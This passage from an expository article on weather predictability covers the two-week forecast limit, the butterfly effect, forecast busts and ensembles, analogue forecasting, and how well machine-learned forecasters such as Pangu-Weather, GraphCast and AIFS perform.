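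Craig and Selz took realistic starting errors from ECMWF's data assimilation and rescaled them to different sizes in five experiments, each with 12 starting dates and five forecasts per date. They counted a forecast as useful until the difference energy reached half its saturation value, which corresponds roughly to an ACC of 0.6. Forecasts stayed useful for 8.5 days with errors of today's size and for 13 days with the smallest errors. They found that cutting today's errors to about a tenth is enough to reach the 13-day limit.

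The first tenfold cut in initial error therefore extends the forecast range by about 4.5 days. In the simulations, further cuts add almost nothing, because the smaller errors first grow quickly through storms and outflow. If errors had a constant doubling time, it would be about 1.4 days, since a tenfold cut equals 3.3 doublings. A second tenfold cut would then add another 4.5 days, and a third would extend the range to 22 days.

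The exact figure of 13 days is less certain than this levelling off. Craig and Selz used a grid spacing of 40 km, which is too coarse to resolve individual storms, so the first stage of error growth depended on a parameterization with random variations. Judt's finer mesh avoided much of that problem, but both he and Zhang and colleagues studied fewer cases. Still, experiments with quite different designs all gave a limit of around two weeks or somewhat longer.

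Real forecasts have more room to improve than these perfect-model experiments suggest. By Craig and Selz's measure, ECMWF's forecasts have a range of about seven days. A perfect model would add one or two days, and better starting states about four more. Much of this improvement could come from better models and better use of existing observations. From 2002 to 2018, ECMWF's operational forecasts gained 1.1 days of range, while forecasts made with the fixed system behind ERA5 gained only 0.3. The fixed system benefited only from better observations, so Craig and Selz attribute about a quarter of the progress to observations and the rest to better models and data assimilation. They also estimate that a forecast effectively uses only four or five days of past observations, although the weather stays predictable for longer. This suggests that existing observations contain more information than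 forecasters now extract.

### Whether butterflies matter in practice

Durran and Gingrich accept that flows with a k^(−5/3) spectrum have a finite forecast limit, but they dispute the common inference that actual forecasts fail because of tiny disturbances. They first cite an experiment in Lorenz's 1969 paper that most later researchers overlooked. Lorenz placed a small error at nearly the shortest wavelength in his model, then an error of the same absolute size at the longest wavelength. The forecast failed equally quickly in both cases.

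Errors spread from large scales to small ones much faster than from small to large. If a large weather system is slightly out of place, so is everything it carries, and the small features soon become entirely wrong. Their errors then spread back to larger scales, just as they would if they had been there from the start. A researcher looking at the forecast after a few hours could easily conclude that the errors began at the smallest scales, because the relative error becomes noticeable there first.

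Large-scale motions contain much more energy than small ones, so an error that is large for a small eddy is negligible for a weather system. Durran and Gingrich compare wavelengths of 10 km and 400 km. With a k^(−5/3) spectrum, a 100% error in the energy at 10 km is equal in absolute terms to an error of (10/400)^(5/3), or 0.2%, at 400 km. They also apply the 0.2% to wind speeds, but energy depends on the square of the speed, so the equivalent error in the wind is nearer 5%, which is still small. Even if butterflies all over the world caused a 100% error in the energy at a wavelength of 10 cm, an error of a billionth of one per cent in the energy at 400 km would do as much harm to the forecast.

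Durran and Gingrich also tested the effect of removing initial errors at different scales. They used Rotunno and Snyder's version of Lorenz's model, changed so that error growth slows smoothly near saturation, and began with errors similar to those in real forecasts. Removing every initial error at wavelengths below 400 km made virtually no difference after the first six hours. Removing the errors above 400 km instead improved the forecast considerably. At a wavelength of about 100 km, the error then took three times as long to reach a third of its saturation value.

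They compared the simple model with 100-member forecasts of two winter storms on the American East Coast, made with a US Navy weather model on a 5 km grid. The errors in these forecasts were also largest at the longest wavelengths from the start and grew at many scales at once. The simple model reproduced this growth well, although it leaves out storm clouds and baroclinic instability, the process by which large weather systems draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. It is therefore a reasonable guide to forecasts of a day or two at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres, but not to forecasts for the second week.

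The objection is convincing for the practical limit, but it does not refute the intrinsic limit. In Craig and Selz's results, today's errors grow mainly at large scales, as Durran and Gingrich argue, so reducing those errors is the way to better forecasts. Once the errors are down to about a tenth of their present size, they grow mainly through storms, and reducing them further gains little. Measuring only the small scales perfectly would not remove the limit either, because even a very small error in the large-scale flow would soon produce new small-scale errors.

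### Whether the equations themselves can break down

A perfect starting state would in principle give a perfect forecast, because the equations are deterministic. Palmer asks what happens as the starting error approaches zero without reaching it. If the forecast for any chosen date then approaches the true outcome, mathematicians say it depends continuously on the starting state. If it doesn't, the forecast limit is strict, and only an error of exactly zero would remove it. In 2024, Palmer wrote that nobody knew which was true of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid.

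Palmer linked this question to a mathematical problem that was then unsolved and for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, where its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time.

AI has since solved the problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that singularities can form, found by an internal OpenAI system and checked by computer in the proof language Lean. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. This forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks. Its speed grows without bound despite viscosity, while total energy stays finite.

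The official problem allows an outside force on the fluid, but many mathematicians were more interested in the case without one. On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a proof for that case, also produced with extensive help from AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines their strategy. They computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then showed that an exact solution lies close to it. The Lean version of the proof assumes that the numerical solution exists. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the file establishing this was still unpublished on 21 November, though Buckmaster and Alpöge said it would follow soon.

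Neither result answers Palmer's question, because a singularity occurs in a single flow and Palmer asked about the distance between two. Singularities are still relevant, because the growth of that distance is bounded only while the flow is smooth. If the wind changes by at most G metres per second per metre, a small difference from a neighbouring flow grows no faster than e^(Gt). Shrinking the initial difference then shrinks the later one, so the forecast depends continuously on the starting state. This guarantee ends at a singularity, where G becomes infinite.

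The two proofs therefore show that the guarantee can fail for some flows, but not that ordinary weather ever develops a singularity, or that flows close to a singular one separate in the way Lorenz described. Both proofs also concern an idealised fluid of constant density, whereas air is compressible. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, such singularities have no immediate practical consequences because real fluids, such as air, consist of molecules.

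If the air's motion stays smooth, viscosity rules out a strict limit, but this does not help forecasters. Viscosity damps motions below a certain size, so Lorenz's sum of turnover times has a last term. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) considers a wind of 10 metres per second and turbulence about 1 km across. By its formulas, the smallest eddies are about 0.2 mm wide, move at about 6 cm per second and turn over in about 3 milliseconds. Stopping the sum in the table at that size would shorten it by less than a second.

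Errors smaller than 6 cm per second no longer follow Lorenz's sum and instead grow exponentially, as in his 1963 equations. The forecast range therefore again increases with the logarithm of the precision and has no strict upper bound. But these errors grow by a factor of e, or 2.7, about every 3 milliseconds, so extending the forecast by one second would require an initial error about 10^137 times smaller. Valadão and colleagues point out that the random motion of molecules would disturb the flow long before the error became that small.

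## Why does a single forecast fail suddenly?

The limit of about two weeks is an average over many forecasts. An individual forecast can fail within a week, and forecasters often describe such failures as sudden. ECMWF's training material, for example, describes a forecast "bust" as a "sudden and pronounced drop" in performance. But errors grow continuously in the equations, so the apparent suddenness needs an explanation.

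### Steady growth can look sudden

Suppose a forecast starts with a storm 20 km from its true position, and the error doubles every two days. People in a coastal town preparing for the storm notice nothing wrong as long as the error stays below 300 km, because the storm still arrives.

| Day | Error in the storm's position | Increase over the past two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 km | – |
| 2 | 40 km | 20 km |
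| 4 | 80 km | 40 km |
| 6 | 160 km | 80 km |
| 8 | 320 km | 160 km |
| 10 | 640 km | 320 km |

The forecast looks sound for six days and is useless by day 10, even though its error grows by the same factor each day and would follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The day it fails depends on how much error the user can tolerate. For a fishing fleet that can tolerate an error of only 100 km, the same forecast would fail during day 5.

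Real errors behave much like this on average. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten learned forecasters from 30 starting dates and measured their errors in the 500 hPa height, the height at which air pressure falls to about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that steer the weather. The errors doubled every 1.5 to 2.3 days for the first five to eight days, then grew more slowly as they approached saturation.

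Forecasts fail at different ranges because their errors differ in starting size or growth rate. A six-day forecast can be good on Monday and very poor on Tuesday.

### Some states amplify errors far more than others

In Lorenz's three equations, how much an error grows depends on where the state lies on the two-winged attractor. Palmer illustrates this with small rings of starting states, each in effect an ensemble. A ring that starts in one place travels around a wing without growing. A ring that starts lower down stretches into a banana shape and then a boomerang, and it becomes unclear whether the real system will cross to the other wing. When a ring starts almost midway between the wings, its states scatter so widely that the ensemble has no predictive value.

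The linear equations for the error show how large these differences can be. Very close to the steady state at the centre of a wing, an error grows on average as e^(0.094t) and takes about 7.4 units of model time to double. Between the wings lies the point X = Y = Z = 0, where the fluid is at rest. Close to this point, the equations for the errors in X and Y reduce to

d(δX)/dt = −10 δX + 10 δY

d(δY)/dt = 28 δX − δY

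The fastest-growing error now grows as e^(11.8t) and doubles every 0.06 units, more than a hundred times as fast as at the centre of a wing. The long-run average doubling time is 0.77 units. The fluid never settles at any of these points, but the rate at which errors grow varies widely as it moves from near one point to near another.

The fluid at rest is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, and a tiny push determines which way the rolls will turn. Two forecasts can be nearly identical as they approach this state and then end up on different wings, with the fluid turning in opposite directions.

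### Forecast busts over Europe

The real atmosphere has similar thresholds, such as the one at which a storm forms. A forecast with a small enough starting error would stay on the right side of the threshold, but an error as large as today's may put it on the wrong side.

*Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe* (Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues, 2013) traced some of ECMWF's worst forecasts to such storms. An earlier version in ECMWF's newsletter (Rodwell, 2012) defines a European bust as a six-day forecast of the 500 hPa height whose root-mean-square error exceeds 60 metres and whose ACC, normally around 0.8, is below 0.4. The error threshold excludes days with small errors, and the ACC threshold excludes forecasts with roughly the right pattern.

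Counting one forecast a day, ECMWF had about 70 busts in 1990 (roughly one forecast in five) and about five in 2011 (roughly one in 73). Forecasts made with a fixed system improved only slightly over the same period, so most of this progress, too, probably came from better models and data assimilation.

Five busts a year are too few to reveal a pattern, so Rodwell and colleagues used the fixed system, which produced 584 busts between January 1989 and June 2010. They averaged the starting states of these forecasts. The clearest features were over North America, six days before the forecasts failed in Europe. A trough, or southward dip in the jet stream, lay over the Rocky Mountains, with warm, moist air to its east that held plenty of energy for storms. By the sixth day, the actual weather typically included a high over northern Europe that blocked the usual flow from the west.

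Clusters of storms often form in the warm air ahead of such a trough. Rodwell and colleagues calculated how the winds alone would have moved the trough and found that it actually moved east more slowly, probably because of the heat that the storms released. An error in forecasting the storms can therefore become an error in the position of a large wave in the jet stream. Developing low-pressure systems probably amplify the error further as the wave crosses the Atlantic.

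To check the pattern on new data, Rodwell and colleagues selected 84 later starting times with a strong trough and energetic air to its east. Six-day errors over western Europe were about 30% larger than in other forecasts. The researchers compared this situation to the part of Lorenz's attractor where paths divide. The trough and storms raise the risk of a bust, but most of the 84 forecasts can't have ended in one, because ECMWF had only about five busts in 2011.

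On 10 April 2011, forecasts from five of the world's leading centres all failed over Europe, although the British forecast recovered sooner than the others. The centres used different solvers, so a fault in one solver can't explain all five failures.

Like storms over North America, tropical storms can cause busts. *Investigating the dynamics of error growth in ECMWF medium-range forecast busts* (Lillo and Parsons, 2017) finds that busts are most frequent in September and October, when many tropical storms in the central Atlantic turn towards the pole. Zhang (2026) explains in *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* that such a storm can disturb the jet stream and send out waves that change the weather thousands of kilometres downstream.

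The timing of a change in the weather pattern also matters. *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (Hauser and colleagues, 2026) examines six-day forecasts from 1979 to 2023. About 60% of both the very poor and the very good forecasts covered a change from one large-scale weather pattern to another, but the change came significantly later in the poor ones. Starting errors have more time to grow before a late change. Timing may also explain why highs over northern Europe, which often appear at the end of Rodwell's busts, dominate Hauser's very good forecasts. It is hard to predict when such a high will form, but once it has formed it tends to persist.

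### How sudden failures average into a smooth decline

Published skill curves don't show these sudden failures because they average many forecasts. The average of ten forecasts can decline gradually even if each one keeps an ACC of 0.9 until it fails, then drops to 0.1 within a day.

| Day | Forecasts still good | Forecasts that have failed | Average ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 |
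| 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

The average declines gradually and falls below 0.6 just before day 8, although no single forecast ever scores near 0.6. Real forecasts fail less abruptly than these, but the average curve alone doesn't show how abruptly they fail.

Rare failures also barely change the average score. If five six-day forecasts a year score 0.3 instead of 0.8, the yearly average falls by only 0.007. A system can therefore have a higher average score than its rivals and still have more busts, so researchers have to count busts separately.

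### Whether learned forecasters fail on the same days

Learned forecasters usually start from the same analysis as the solver, so we would expect them to fail on many of the same days. The evidence so far suggests that they share some failures but not all. In forecasts for 2020, *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for comparing weather models, found some European busts common to both, and other days when only the learned forecasters did badly.

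More recent learned forecasters have fewer busts than the solver. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts busts, defined as six-day forecasts with an ACC below 0.4, between June 2024 and February 2026. ECMWF's solver, the IFS, had six over Europe, 14 over North America and 12 over East Asia. A hybrid, in which a learned forecast gently steers the IFS at scales above 2,000 km, had three, nine and five in the same regions. The learned AIFS had slightly fewer busts than the hybrid.

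The smoothness of AIFS forecasts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hybrid keeps the fine detail of the IFS and still has only about half as many busts. On some days, the AIFS apparently gets the large-scale flow right when the IFS doesn't. However, the counts are small, since the IFS had only six European busts in about 640 forecasts.

Polichtchouk and colleagues report that the hybrid and AIFS sometimes failed on different dates, even though the network that steers the hybrid is closely related to AIFS. Fairly small differences between models can therefore affect which forecasts fail. The paper does not report how many bust dates the IFS and AIFS shared.

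Learned forecasters also make similar errors. For each forecast, Garg and colleagues split the squared error of their ten models into a part common to all of them and a part specific to each. The common part was about 50% of the total on day 1 and 60% on day 5. It would have been about 10% if the models' errors had been unrelated. They attribute the common part mainly to the atmosphere's unpredictability. But all ten models started from ERA5, so errors in that starting state would also have affected all of them. They did not include an equation solver in the comparison.

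Zhang made the closest direct comparison of error patterns, using 108 forecasts that began when tropical cyclones were forming. The IFS and NeuralGCM, a model from Google, developed very similar errors outside the tropics. For Hurricanes Larry and Laura, even the maps of the errors looked alike. But NeuralGCM solves equations for the large-scale flow and uses learned components only for smaller processes, so its results may not apply to a purely learned model.

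Solvers have predicted some kinds of sudden change better than learned models have. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports one such case in its title. But users may notice fewer sudden changes between one day's learned forecast and the next. ECMWF's newsletter describes learned forecasts as less "jumpy" than the solver's, so today's forecast for Saturday is less likely to contradict yesterday's.

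### What ensemble spread can warn of

An ensemble can show in advance that a forecast is at risk of failing. If the atmosphere could soon develop in either of two ways, some members follow one and some the other, and the spread between them grows quickly. Palmer describes how relief agencies use this information. They set a threshold in advance, and when the ensemble's probability of an extreme event exceeds it, they send food, medicine and shelter before the event happens.

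In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so over many forecasts the spread should match the typical error of the ensemble mean. ECMWF's solver ensemble achieves this to within a few per cent from day 3 for the main variables, except temperature near the ground, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). Learned ensembles can also achieve this match. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) presents one called ASTRA. From day 9, spread and error match more closely in ASTRA than in ECMWF's ensemble or in GenCast, an earlier learned ensemble.

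Even a perfectly reliable ensemble gives no warning of many individual failures. Suppose the spread in a town's temperature forecast is 2 °C on 900 ordinary days and 4 °C on 100 unstable days, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If a user counts any error above 4 °C as a failure, the forecast fails on about 5% of the ordinary days and 32% of the unstable ones. A large spread is a useful warning, because the risk is seven times as high on those days. But the ordinary days produce 41 failures and the unstable days only 32, because there are nine times as many ordinary days.

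Real ensembles have further weaknesses. Rodwell and colleagues found that the spread over Europe increased when there was a trough over the Rockies, but they could not establish whether it increased enough to match the larger errors. An ensemble also represents only the uncertainties that its designers included. If every member uses a model that forms storms too late, their forecasts may be very similar and all wrong.

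The spread also indicates the size of an error better than its location. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned ensemble and a conventional statistical one on short-range rain forecasts for Belgium. In both, the spread gave an estimate of the error at almost all scales, but the members were very poor at showing where the errors would occur. This result may not carry over to forecasts of large weather systems several days ahead.

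Learned forecasters take so little computation that an ensemble can be run with more members whenever the atmosphere is hard to predict. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) suggest varying ensemble size this way, but add that researchers first need to better understand how the skill of learned forecasters depends on the state of the atmosphere.

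### Three meanings of "critical regime"

The claim that forecasting from patterns works only up to a critical regime can refer to three different situations.

One kind of failure occurs when a forecast reaches its horizon, the point at which it is no better than the seasonal average. Even solving the exact equations wouldn't help, because they would amplify the same error in the starting conditions.

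A critical regime can also be an unstable state of the flow, such as a trough over the Rockies with storms developing ahead of it. This can ruin a forecast long before the average horizon. Solving the equations does not remove the instability, and in April 2011 the forecasts of five centres that solved them failed together. A solver can help if it represents the storms more accurately, and an ensemble can show that several outcomes are possible. A learned forecaster can help in the same ways if it has learned how such situations develop. Its training data includes many examples, because unstable states are not necessarily unusual. The years of ERA5 data used to train AIFS, for instance, cover all 584 of Rodwell's busts.

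The claim is more plausible for weather outside past experience, such as heat well above any previous record. The laws of physics still apply there, but a relationship fitted to past weather may not, so solving the equations could help in principle if the parameterizations also remain accurate. The evidence from actual forecasts is mixed. AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* reports a study in which the solver did better, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds the opposite for heat records.

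These situations can also occur together. A record heatwave may depend on a high-pressure system whose formation is hard to predict. A solver might calculate the temperatures correctly once the high is in place but fail to predict a week ahead that it will form.

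## Why was forecasting from past patterns thought hopeless, and what changed?

People who say that patterns work only up to a critical regime accept that they work some of the time. Many scientists long held a bleaker view, that nobody could forecast the whole atmosphere from its past at all. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, set out the case in detail. It comes down to four steps:

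1. To forecast from past patterns, one needs a past state of the atmosphere that closely resembles the present one.
2. The atmosphere can vary in so many independent ways that close resemblances almost never occur.
3. A rough resemblance will not do, because differences between two states grow.
4. Therefore only the equations can carry a forecast forward.

### Forecasting by analogue

In meteorology, an analogue is a past weather situation that resembles another one. Before computer simulation, analogues were among forecasters' main tools, according to Raoult's *Fast retrieval of weather analogues in a multi-petabyte meteorological archive* (2020). A forecaster looked for an earlier day with a similar weather map and predicted that the weather would develop as it had then.

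Suppose the record contains the states x₁, x₂ and so on up to today's state, x_M. The forecaster searches for a past state x_k whose distance from today's is at most ε, the largest acceptable mismatch. The forecast for T days ahead is whatever followed x_k after T days:

forecast for day M + T = x_(k+T)

The mismatch between the current weather and the past pattern has the same effect as the starting error in a forecast computed from equations, so a closer match keeps the forecast useful for longer.

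Doubts about this method are older than computers. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in the nineteenth century that exactly the same causes never recur, so science has to rely on similar causes having similar effects. Richardson used much the same argument in 1922 to recommend solving the equations instead. Neither could say how similar the best available match would be.

### Lorenz's search for two similar days

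Lorenz looked for such matches in a second 1969 paper, mainly to find out how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. If two days had very similar weather, either one could be treated as the other plus a small error. The rate at which the weather diverged afterwards would then show how fast errors grow, without relying on a model.

Lorenz had the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere, twice a day for five years (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021, *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*). In these roughly 3,650 maps of each surface, he found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

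The lack of close matches undermined Lorenz's experiment because large differences grow more slowly than small ones, so mediocre matches would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Lorenz concluded that the growth rate of very small errors could not be measured directly from the atmospheric record. He also expected analogue forecasting to fail in practice, because the record probably contained no good match for any given day.

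### Why a match would take 10^30 years

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how long a weather record would have to be to give a 95% chance of finding a past state that matched a given one to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

The calculation needs only two quantities. D is the number of independent features in which two weather maps can differ, known as degrees of freedom, and α is the chance that two arbitrary maps agree closely enough in one of them. The chance that they agree in all of them is α^D. If the record contains L independent maps, the chance that none of them matches is (1 − α^D)^L. Setting this to 5% gives

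L ≈ 3 / α^D

The table assumes, for illustration, that α is one in ten and that each day supplies one independent map.

| Features that must match | Maps needed | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 10 months |
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 5 | 300,000 | 800 years |
| 10 | 3 × 10^10 | 80 million years |
| 32 | 3 × 10^32 | 10^30 years |

Van den Dool estimated that finding a match for the weather pattern over the hemisphere would take about 10^30 years, or nearly 10^20 times the age of the universe. With 10 to 100 years of data, one could expect to match only two or three features, or a small area.

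Waiting for more data hardly helps. Platzer and colleagues show that the typical distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/D), where L is the amount of data and D is the number of features. With 32 features, halving the mismatch requires about four billion times as much data. ERA5 covers some 87 years, about 17 times as long as Lorenz's record, yet by this rule its best match would be less than 10% closer than his. Faster computers don't solve the problem either. Raoult built a search engine that finds analogues in ERA5 almost instantly, but it can only find days that the archive contains.

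### Many moving parts matter more than chaos

Cecconi and colleagues show that chaos is not the cause of these numbers. A set of simple oscillators, such as pendulums, swinging at unrelated rates is not chaotic, and small errors in it grow slowly. But with enough pendulums, the set practically never returns to an earlier arrangement. The average wait for a return is one divided by the probability of the arrangement (Kac's lemma), and this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of pendulums increases.

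They also tested a chaotic model that Lorenz devised in 1996, in which each variable stands for the weather at one point on a circle of latitude. With 20 variables, the model's states filled an attractor of about 6.6 dimensions. With 21 variables, the attractor had only 3.1 dimensions. The dimension normally rises with the number of variables, but it fell here because of the settings they chose. They then searched up to ten million past states for matches. In the 21-variable version they could find states within about a ten-thousandth of the greatest possible distance, but in the 20-variable version only within about a hundredth. The rarity of good matches therefore depended more on the number of independent ways in which the system varied than on the total number of variables.

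The distinction helps where large, slow motions vary in only a few ways. Another model added small, fast variables to large, slow ones. Its full attractor had about ten dimensions, but a coarse comparison of states gave only about three. A match that was poor in detail could still be good enough to forecast the slow variables.

Tides are the main practical success that Cecconi and colleagues cite. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had established the governing equations long before anyone could solve them for a real coastline. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead forecast tides from past records. They described the water level in a harbour as a sum of 10 or 20 regular oscillations. They took the frequencies from astronomy and the strength and timing of each oscillation from the harbour's own record. Mechanical computers made of gears and pulleys added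 up the oscillations, and some were used until about fifty years ago.

Cecconi and colleagues attribute this success to the small number of features that matter in a tide. But Kelvin and Darwin's method also differed from analogue forecasting. They fitted a formula to the whole record rather than searching it for an earlier day with the same tide, so they could forecast combinations of oscillations that had never occurred. In the same way, someone who measured the period of every pendulum could forecast the whole set without waiting for an arrangement to recur.

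### A rule does not need a matching day

The case against forecasting from past patterns therefore wrongly assumes that one needs a close past match to the present state. A close match is necessary for looking up what happened next, but not for fitting a rule to past data.

Suppose 32 towns form a ring, and tomorrow's temperature in each town, measured as a departure from normal, is a weighted sum of today's departures in that town and its two neighbours. The three weights are the same for every town and every day. A forecaster who doesn't know the weights could look for a past day when all 32 towns had temperatures matching today's, and use the following day's temperatures as the forecast. If each town independently has a one in ten chance of matching, this search needs a record of about 10^30 years. Another forecaster could guess that tomorrow's temperatures are a weighted sum and calculate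 the three weights. One pair of consecutive days gives 32 equations for them, so two days of exact measurements are usually enough. The rule then also works for temperature patterns that have never occurred before.

Meteorologists had taken steps in this direction before neural networks. Van den Dool proposed constructing an analogue by combining several past maps. If today's map equals 60% of one map plus 40% of another, the forecast is 60% of what followed the first plus 40% of what followed the second. This method is exact if the weather follows a linear rule, and a fair approximation while departures from normal remain small. *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, from the climate research institute IRI, describes a version that combines past patterns of sea-surface temperature. The combination is closer to the present state than any single past pattern. Other forecasters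 fit a linear rule to a few dozen of the nearest analogues. Platzer and colleagues report that this also recovers how small differences develop near the present state.

A neural network fits one nonlinear rule to the entire record. The rule for the atmosphere is far more complicated than three weights, but two of its properties make it possible to learn from a few decades of data.

One change is that the network learns a rule for forecasting only six hours ahead. If errors double every two days, the difference between two similar states grows by about 9% in six hours but by a factor of 32 in ten days. Similar inputs therefore give much more similar outputs over six hours, so the network can more safely fill in the gaps between its training examples. For longer forecasts, it repeats the six-hour step.

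The other is that the rule is mostly local. Air moving at 30 metres per second travels about 650 km in six hours, so this evening's weather in Paris depends mainly on current conditions over western Europe and the nearby Atlantic. A low-pressure system approaching France may resemble hundreds of earlier ones, even if the weather over Australia was different every time. Forty years of ERA5 contain about 58,000 global states. Dividing each into regions of 1,000 by 1,000 km gives some 30 million regional examples, although many are near-duplicates.

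Analogue forecasters had already seen that local weather recurs. In a paper in *Monthly Weather Review*, van den Dool forecast the weather at a single spot in 12-hour steps and usually had several good analogues. The forecasts beat persistence, the assumption that nothing changes, by more in the second step than in the first. How much the analogues disagreed also predicted very well how good the forecast would be, much like the spread of an ensemble.

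Hassanzadeh and colleagues likewise think that forty years of data sufficed, rather than 10^30, partly because networks fit a smooth rule instead of looking up a similar past state. They also suggest that networks learn from similar events in other regions, that the old estimates may have assumed too many degrees of freedom, and that coarse-graining the training data slows the growth of errors. Nobody has yet derived from theory how much data a network needs for a given accuracy, so they cannot say how much each factor contributes.

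Cecconi and colleagues had argued more broadly that the need for enormous records affects every method that relies on how often sequences of states recur, and that forecasts from data alone soon run into problems in systems like the weather. Their reasoning about recurrence still holds, but it does not cover methods that learn from states which never recur as a whole. Their conclusion about weather forecasting proved wrong within about a decade, although learned forecasters still rely on an equation solver for most of their training data.

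### The models that changed the picture

The results that overturned the old view date from 2022 to 2024 and came mostly from technology companies. The chipmaker NVIDIA and academic partners introduced FourCastNet in 2022. It breaks weather maps into waves of different lengths and learns how to transform those waves. NVIDIA's current version, FourCastNet 3, produces ensembles by adding random patterns that vary smoothly in space and time.

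Pangu-Weather, published by the Chinese company Huawei in 2023, consists of four networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead respectively. It can forecast 127 hours ahead with five 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step, or seven steps instead of 127 hourly ones. Each network is a transformer, a design that learns which parts of the input matter most for each part of the output.

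Google DeepMind's GraphCast, also from 2023, passes information along the links of a mesh that covers the globe. Short links connect neighbouring points, and long ones let distant regions influence each other within a single step. Microsoft first trained its Aurora model, which followed in 2024, on a mixture of weather and climate datasets, then adapted it to particular tasks.

GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, is a diffusion model that produces an ensemble of forecasts. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible weather map for 12 hours later, guided by the two preceding states. Starting again from different noise produces another member of the ensemble. ECMWF's AIFS also has an ensemble version, which adds random noise inside the network.

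Ensembles need a score that takes all their members into account. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower values are better:

CRPS = average |member − observed| − ½ × average |member − member|

The second average is taken over all pairs of members. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error. Suppose a storm will bring a town either 20 mm of rain or none, with equal probability. An ensemble in which every member forecasts 10 mm scores 10 whatever happens. An ensemble in which half the members forecast 20 mm and the other half forecast none scores 10 − 5 = 5. Squared error is lowest on average for a single forecast of 10 mm, even though that amount will not fall. Training on the CRPS therefore removes much of the advantage of blurring the forecast.

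*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early comparisons, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Learned forecasters had lower errors than the best equation solvers for up to ten days, by both root-mean-square error and CRPS. Once trained, they were also 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. However, learned models that made a single forecast put weather systems in the right places but smoothed them too much, so they underestimated extreme winds and rain. GenCast produced sharper maps than earlier models.

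### How good learned forecasters are now

By August 2026, learned forecasters beat the best equation solvers on a wide range of common scores, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues. The comparison of forecast busts between AIFS and the IFS also favors the learned forecaster, AIFS. But the common scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, not rare extremes.

Weather services have moved from testing these models to using them. ECMWF runs AIFS both as a single forecast and as an ensemble. Hassanzadeh and colleagues name AIFS and FastNet, which the British Met Office developed with the Alan Turing Institute, as examples of models that leading centres are bringing into operation. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced a learned model that makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

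Learned forecasters' higher scores have not come with a much longer range. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the ACC of the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather for the 500 hPa height fell to 0.6 after 9.3 days. The ACC of a similar network they trained on a coarser grid of about 100 km fell to 0.6 after 9.1 days. ECMWF's unperturbed solver forecast reaches that level on day 8 or 9, and its ensemble mean on about day 10. These figures come from different periods and reference data, so differences of a few hours mean little. Part of the learned forecasters' advantage over a single solver forecast may also come from smoothing.

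Learned forecasters no longer need a past day that resembles today, but the error in their starting analysis still grows.

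## Do learned forecasters reproduce the growth of tiny errors?

Errors the size of those in today's starting conditions grow at about the same rate in a learned forecaster as in an equation solver. In a solver, much smaller errors grow far faster at first, mostly through storm clouds, and this fast growth sets the intrinsic limit. Researchers can't tell from the usual scores whether the same happens in a learned forecaster, because those scores come from forecasts that start with today's larger errors. Instead, they start a model from several almost identical states and measure how fast the forecasts drift apart.

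Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, were the first to test whether a learned forecaster, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the growth of tiny errors. Its forecasts drifted apart roughly as a solver's do when the starting errors were about today's size, but showed none of the solver's fast early growth when the errors were tiny. Taken at face value, this would mean that forecasts could reach any distance ahead if the starting data were accurate enough.

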